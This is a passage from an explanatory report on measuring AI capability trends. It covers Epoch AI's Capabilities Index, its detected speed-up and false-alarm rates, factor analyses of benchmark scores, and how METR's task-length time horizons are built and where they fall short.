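The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year of progress was about as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate did not depend much on any particular benchmark. Refitting the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, gave a median of 0.54. The starting date made more difference. Including the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

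The index puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6, although many people thought the later step was less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed it less because OpenAI had released several other models in between, such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. Either way, the gap between two famous models is a poor measure of a jump if models released between them had already made most of the gain.

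Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. By this conversion, a rise of 0.55 units in the index corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by 7.6, so steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

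This is useful evidence that the index captures something beyond the tests that went into it, but weaker evidence that the spacing between its scores is right. Almost any two measures of AI capability will correlate strongly over a period when models improved at nearly everything, and a moderately curved relation could also produce a high R².

### The change of pace in April 2024

To look for a change in speed, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments to the frontier and found that the fit was best with a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for declaring an acceleration. With the pre-2023 data included, the ratio was about 1.7.

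Epoch AI reported that progress on the published scale sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. It used scores going back to December 2021 and urged caution about the earliest ones. Epoch AI also noted that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI pointed out that AI companies have aimed their training at such tasks, so progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

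The date is puzzling, since the first reasoning models came out only in September 2024. One possible explanation is that the fitted curve consists of two segments that have to meet, so it cannot jump in September and will tend to bend some months earlier. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to the others. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. If we extend the steeper reasoning-model line backwards, the two cross around February 2024. The apparent slope change in April may therefore have been a jump in level and a change in slope together in the autumn.

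The gap between the lines was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. But o1-mini's score of 136.6 was within the range expected from the older trend. Epoch AI calculated a 90% chance that the next record on that trend would fall between about 127 and 138. The change in trend became clear only after a series of later records.

### How often the method raises a false alarm

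Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew each model's true capability. In a typical run, they created 600 models over ten years, each with a single capability value. Capability rose steadily across successive models until the start of 2027, then twice as fast. Each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They then ran the whole procedure on the scores and looked for a break in the estimated frontier.

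With moderate noise, the procedure detected the doubling within two to three months if all models sped up, but took longer if only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a larger acceleration was not much easier to detect.

The researchers also created data with no acceleration, and the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real doubling and that the procedure always finds it. Out of 100 periods, the procedure would raise 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside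 other evidence.

The test was also fairly easy, because the invented models had no strong or weak subjects. Real models are better at some subjects than others, so it is unclear whether one number can describe them at all.

### Weights, new tests and shifting scores

Because the index uses average scores, its results depend on how people divide questions into benchmarks. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as one benchmark. Splitting it into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Similarly, a model that improved only at mathematics would make a bigger jump on an index with six mathematics benchmarks than on an index with two.

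When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores all lie on the flat part of the curve, and it is difficult to tell a very hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The first model to do well on one may then get too much credit until other models' results show how hard the test is. This uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, where people look for jumps.

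Companies can also train models towards well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading company had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of average progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

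Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so every new result can slightly change old ones. Between two published versions, DeepSeek's R1 rose from 138.0 to 139.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. A shift of 1.7 points is about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. That is negligible over several years but not for a jump of a few months, so anyone measuring such a jump should take all the scores from the same version and give its date.

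### The 2026 revision

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026. It had previously estimated error bars by drawing many random samples from the scores and refitting the index to each. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which Barry developed with Emilia Álvarez and which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The formula for the expected score is the same, but a Bayesian model now produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model's published score is the average of its plausible capability values, and the error bar covers the middle 90% of them.

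The new statistical model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, with less noise for scores close to 0% or 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because Epoch AI fixes their scores. Every other AI model's error bar shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

The main practical gain is in comparing models. Each set of plausible values includes every model, so one can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another by counting how often it scores higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. Separate error bars for two models aren't enough to calculate these probabilities, because the errors in the models' scores may be related. For instance, if a benchmark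 is harder than Epoch AI estimates, every model that was tested on it should have a higher score. The probabilities don't account for doubt about whether the sigmoid is the right curve or whether capability is a single number.

The revision changed ECI scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but it made perfect benchmark scores more of a problem. The new statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) identified the sensitivity to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In log-odds, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99.99% is 9.2, although the scores are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. The old method compared scores directly, so the difference would barely have affected it. Epoch AI limits the problem by including only models with at least four scores between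 10% and 90%, though it keeps those models' extreme scores.

### The current frontier

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted in September, at 14 points a year, predicted about 168 for that date, so the new record was about six points above trend, or five months early. It was at the upper edge of the 90% range for the next record, about 164 to 174. The score is unusual but not clear evidence of a break in the trend, and Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was only one data point.

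By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a trial on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, neither model met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

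## Whether one general factor lies behind the scores

The ECI gives each model one capability value and predicts all its scores from that value. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities do not really reduce to one number, and say they made the assumption for simplicity. The predictions are still fairly good, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some errors form a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the predictions were too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

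Psychologists have long debated the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones, and proposed that a single ability was responsible. A general factor is a hidden variable, like Spearman's single ability, that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Calculating one takes only arithmetic, but explaining what produced it is much harder.

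### Extracting the factor

Suppose eight models take two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| F | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| G | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| H | 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.67, and so do the two programming tests. Each mathematics test correlates at 0.5 with each programming test.

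Principal component analysis then rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Here the four tests have equal weights of 0.5, and the component's variance equals the total of any row of the correlation table, which is 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.67. The component therefore explains 2.67 ÷ 4, or 67%, of the variance.

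The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. It adds the mathematics scores and subtracts the programming scores, and its variance is 1 + 0.67 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.67, or 17% of the total. The last two components each explain 8%. To decide how many components to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and discard any component that is no larger than chance would produce.

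The first component of 67% in this table could come entirely from release dates rather than from a general ability. Suppose models A to D came out in 2025 and models E to H in 2023. Every 2025 model averages 70 and every 2023 model averages 30, so no model is better overall than any other from its year. Within either year, algebra and geometry are uncorrelated, and each mathematics test has a correlation of −0.5 with each programming test.

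### What studies of language models found

The first studies seemed to contradict each other. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85% of the variance. A second set of 88 models gave the same figure. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

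The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because Ilić reported an unrotated first factor, while Burnell and colleagues rotated theirs, turning the axes so that each lines up with a cluster of tests. Rotation divides the shared variance more evenly among the factors. In the table of eight models, it would turn components of 67% and 17% into a mathematics factor and a programming factor of 42% each, from the same scores. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor behind them. With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

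Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these, instead of model size, to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied their method to 4,395 models and found that the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance.

Later studies also found a large first factor, but its share of the variance in scores differed. Ilić and Gignac put it at 66% in a revised analysis of 591 models and 12 tests. They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, but only 19 models had scores on all five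 benchmarks. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, used a more varied set of tests and found the lowest share, about half. It also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, with positive weights for tests of operating computers and doing office work, and negative weights for video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that this fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on models that can carry out tasks, especially in software.

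### Growth over time and in size

Across children of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children grow. Similarly, models from different years may show a general factor because later models have usually had more computing power, more data and better training methods.

Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So models that scored above the line on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. But progress did not follow a straight line on every benchmark, so some of the effect of time probably remained.

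Comparing only models released at about the same time would be a better check. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models. The decline suggests that models were becoming more specialised as reasoning models arrived. However, the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, so replacing one model in the last group could change its result completely.

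Model size may also produce a general factor. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. After controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Before this adjustment, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and Kearns concluded that this factor was mainly a proxy for size.

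The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. When Kearns included size in the analysis and converted the scores to log-odds after correcting for guessing, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But converting the scores without including size produced almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. The change of scale, not the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have caused the split. The number of abilities that an analysis finds can depend on how the scores are spaced.

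It would be useful to repeat the analysis on models with the same release date and training compute, since two models with the same number of parameters may have had very different amounts of training. If the tests no longer correlated, the general factor would be a measure of how scores rise together with release date and compute. If they still correlated, something else would be making some models better on all the tests, though it could be good data on every subject rather than a single ability.

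A general factor can still be useful if it comes from skills improving together. If adding compute improves nearly every skill, one number is a good summary of the progress from added compute. People are most likely to suspect a jump when progress comes from a new training method, but there is less reason to trust the number then, because the method may improve some skills much more than others.

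### Training targets and the choice of tests

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that appear unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

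The Claudiness component is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on software tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in older models, where those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Neither result rules out a substantial shared ability. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new test also follow the general factor, but it is hard to know which tests are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

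Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the five scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign that the general factor had been masking specialised abilities. But arithmetic alone would produce a similar result, because removing an equally weighted component makes the five remainders add up to zero for every model, so if one is high, others have to be low. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25. The two clear positive correlations are more informative. One was between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and the other was between simple arithmetic problems and programming.

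The choice of tests also matters. Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests and found that their general factors correlated at 0.99. The factor was therefore stable within that collection, but nearly all the tests were subjects from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. A collection that included robotics, long software projects and negotiation might have given a different factor.

The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative approach to measurement, argues that factor analysis needs both a diverse set of tests and a stable population. Human abilities have much the same structure from one decade to the next, but each generation of AI models is different. Factor analysis cannot find an ability that all the models in a sample have, or that all of them lack, because it creates no differences between them. When a model first acquires a new ability, there may therefore be no way to weight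 that advance using earlier data.

The choice of tests can change the distances between models even when their ranking is stable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a single capability scale to 782 models to estimate how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the part of the price fall that came from rising capability by about half under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error.

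### Indices with several axes

One way to deal with separate abilities is to give each model several numbers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, set out a common version of the formula, in which the probability of a correct answer to question i is

P(correct) = σ(a_i · θ − b_i)

Here θ lists the model's abilities, a_i lists how much each ability helps with the question, and b_i is the question's difficulty. The dot means multiplying each ability by its weight in a_i and adding the results, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In other theories, a model needs every relevant skill to succeed. A model that lacks one skill then keeps failing until it learns that skill, at which point its score may jump even though only one ability has changed.

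Comparisons with people show why one axis may not be enough. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. No single scale can rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. A 2026 extension of the ECI to four axes therefore includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. Its axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It was better than a single axis at predicting scores that had been left out of the fitting.

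The extra axes need much more data, and only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs produced different axes until the developers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every axis, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, with a larger improvement expected when more time has passed. The second assumption makes jumps harder to measure because it pulls the estimate for a new model with few test results towards steady progress. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

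*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. It describes 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or volume of work. For each kind, a language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on each scale is calculated from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

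A model's profile does not depend on which other models took the test, so a new release cannot shift older models' scores, whereas on the ECI it can. The profiles also help to predict individual answers. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, both from tasks new to the predictor, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 85% of the time.

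Zhou and colleagues found that, across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were stronger in models trained to work through problems at length. If different kinds of training raise knowledge and reasoning, one can jump without the other.

### How the weights can create or hide a jump

Suppose AI has only two abilities, coding and mathematics, and that both have interval scales. They rise together by ten points a year until developers move all their effort from mathematics to coding. Coding then gains 20 points in a year and mathematics gains nothing. Three indices average the same two abilities with different weights:

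| Year | Coding | Mathematics | Equal weights | 80% coding | 80% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 56 | 44 |

With equal weights, the index rises by its usual ten points and shows no discontinuity. With 80% of the weight on coding, it rises by 16 points, or 1.6 years of progress in one year, which is a discontinuity of about seven months. With 80% on mathematics, it falls about seven months behind trend. In general, if coding has a weight of w, the discontinuity is 2w − 1 years.

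In the first four years, the two abilities are perfectly correlated, one component explains all the variance, and the three indices are identical, so the data cannot show which weights are right. A strong general factor in past data therefore does not guarantee that an index will measure the next advance well. On a real index such as the ECI, the weights come from the mix of benchmarks.

Some conclusions hold whatever the weights are. Coding alone has a discontinuity of one year, and mathematics alone is one year behind trend. Every weighted average of the two falls between those results, provided that the weights are not negative, the past trends are linear and the same models hold both records. If each ability had jumped by at least six months, every such average would have as well. The discontinuity is therefore worth calculating for each ability before combining them.

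If different models have the best scores in two abilities, an index that averages those abilities can jump even though neither best score does. Suppose one model scores 60 in coding and 40 in mathematics, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, both score 50 on the index. A new model that scores 60 in both abilities raises the index record to 60, a year of progress at the old rate, without setting a record in either ability. This may be a real advance for someone who needs a single system to do both kinds of work, but someone who can already send each task to the better model gains very little.

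## Using the length of tasks as the unit

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so the unit comes from outside the tests, whereas the ECI's unit is a convention. A horizon of two hours means something even to a reader who doesn't know how any other model scored.

### Timing people and testing models

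*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person can do 66 of them in 30 seconds or less. One of these is identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

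Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

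Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same sigmoid that the ECI uses, t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The main difference from the ECI is that a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people, not on the scores of AI models. Adding a new model therefore can't change an older model's horizon, but using a new set of tasks can.

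### Reading the curve at 50% and 80%

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. Task length doubles 2.45 times between 25 and 137 minutes, while the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 (at 80%) to zero (at 50%), so β is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or 0.57 per doubling.

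A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds of success are 0.57 × 1.19, or 0.68, which gives a predicted success rate of 66%. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 26%. The predicted 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR does not report horizons at such high success rates, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

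The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simple explanation that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve with each additional stretch of a fixed length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which suggests that its success rate falls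 faster at first, and more slowly later, than a constant chance of failure would predict.

The choice of success rate can also affect the size of a jump. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than that of OpenAI's earlier o3, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer. Some of that difference may be noise. The two percentages would be equal if every system were given the same slope, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding from work for METR that a shared slope generally predicts new results better than a separate slope for each system.

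### What an hour of work measures

Time horizons, unlike ECI scores, form a ratio scale because hours have a true zero. But these hours measure how long tasks take people, so time horizons give a ratio scale for AI capability only if longer tasks are harder for AI in a uniform way.

On METR's software tasks, the logarithm of a task's length explains about 80% of the variation in AI's average success rates. The relationship is weaker elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found little correlation between human time and AI success. Some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, and AI can quickly do some tasks that take people a very long time. METR also has to exclude work that is long only because it is repetitive, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

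The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

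These errors don't necessarily distort a jump. If every task length is too high by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios between horizons stay the same. An error that changes with length can alter the doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimated lengths of the easiest SWE-bench tasks are too low, which would make weaker models' horizons too short. But if the measured length is a power of the true length, the error cancels out when a discontinuity is measured against an exponential trend.

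In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. This possible bias remains untested.

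Nguyen and Fithian found a bigger problem for measuring jumps: difficulty does not always rise steadily as tasks get longer. They estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could look like a jump.

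METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem by accident, because METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation and cuts through the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of each system's ability, which don't depend on converting difficulty into hours, the results almost matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a better measure of ability than of the task lengths it appears to show. That supports using the chart to look for jumps, although the spacing of the ability estimates depends on an assumed sigmoid, as it does in the ECI.

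### A trend that moves with the tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. o3 was well above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. On the new set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had tested a somewhat different selection of models, but the estimates for the same models had also moved:

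| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Between this version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled four times on the old tasks and almost six times on the new ones. The last three models in the table, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, came out a little under four months apart. On the old tasks, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 from o3 to GPT-5 and 2.1 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, which looks like an acceleration. On the new tasks, the factors were 1.8 and 1.5, which looks like a slowdown. The error ranges are too wide to support either conclusion.

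METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so its full trend joins the old estimates for those models to new estimates for later ones. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. Joining two series like this can create a false bend in the trend. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon as they lowered GPT-4's, the joined series understates the progress between those two models and overstates how much progress sped up afterwards.

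METR considers the new set of tasks an improvement, but says their difficulty is probably distributed slightly differently. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. Anyone comparing horizons should therefore take them all from the same version, as with ECI scores.

### Running out of long tasks

To find where a system's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks that the system often fails. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Running the same tasks more times adds little information, because a system tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the about 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

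Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was close to this limit. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

That range is wide enough to change whether Opus 4.6 counts as a jump. In mid-January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 5 to 12 hours takes 5.4 months. Opus 4.6 did it in two and a half, which put it about three months ahead of trend. It would be two months behind if its horizon was really 5.3 hours, and more than 13 months ahead if it was 66 hours. These extremes probably overstate the uncertainty, because both models took the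 same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise both horizons. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon for the same reason.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR's rule of excluding models above that limit from the fit. The rule keeps out poor measurements, but it also removes the results most likely to show a jump. It may make recent progress look slower too, because a model whose true horizon is near 16 hours is included only if it happens to measure below the limit.

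More long tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours. Two people attempting each of 50 forty-hour tasks would need 4,000 hours in total, far more than all the timed attempts for the original paper took.

METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, and they add a separate model, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles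 about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

For comparison, Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours in January and had risen to more than 100 hours by March. A working week is between the two.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system with a week-long horizon on programming tasks therefore can't necessarily do every kind of work that takes a week, or even an hour.

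Extending the scale to longer tasks may also change its spacing. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of time beyond the tasks they analysed, which go up to 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again among longer tasks, horizons will jump without a matching gain in ability, and if it rises more steeply, real progress will look like a slowdown.

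### Steady doubling and infinite horizons

A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a curve that keeps getting steeper when plotted in hours. Opus 4.6 was three months ahead of the exponential trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from a few minutes to about five hours, or a little under two hours a year. Opus 4.6 added another seven hours, which put it more than three years ahead of that linear trend.

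METR found that an exponential trend fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a good fit does not show that every doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in capability. A test might have about as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, and so on for each further doubling. If each release then solves about the same number of additional tasks, the horizon will grow by a roughly constant factor, so linear progress in tasks solved will appear as exponential growth in hours.

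The scale fails altogether for a system that can do tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling would never reach that horizon, so AI Impacts' formula would give an infinite discontinuity, however small the final improvement was.

To see how this could happen, suppose that a system's chance of a fatal error in each hour of work falls by one percentage point a year:

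| Year | Chance of a fatal error per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 2 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 2% | 34 hours |
| 4 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 5 | 0% | Infinite |

The error rate falls by the same amount every year, with no discontinuity. The horizon grows faster and faster and becomes infinite in the fifth year. Taking its logarithm doesn't help, because that also goes to infinity. Before the fifth year, someone could easily mistake the first few horizons for a noisy exponential trend.

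A real system would probably never reach an error rate of exactly zero, but Cotra describes another way for horizons to become almost unlimited. Several people would find it nearly impossible to share the work of debugging one failing test, but they can usually divide a month-long project and almost always a year-long one. If long projects are just collections of shorter tasks, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by having some copies of itself manage others. Its measured horizon could then go from weeks to years with little change in its underlying ability.

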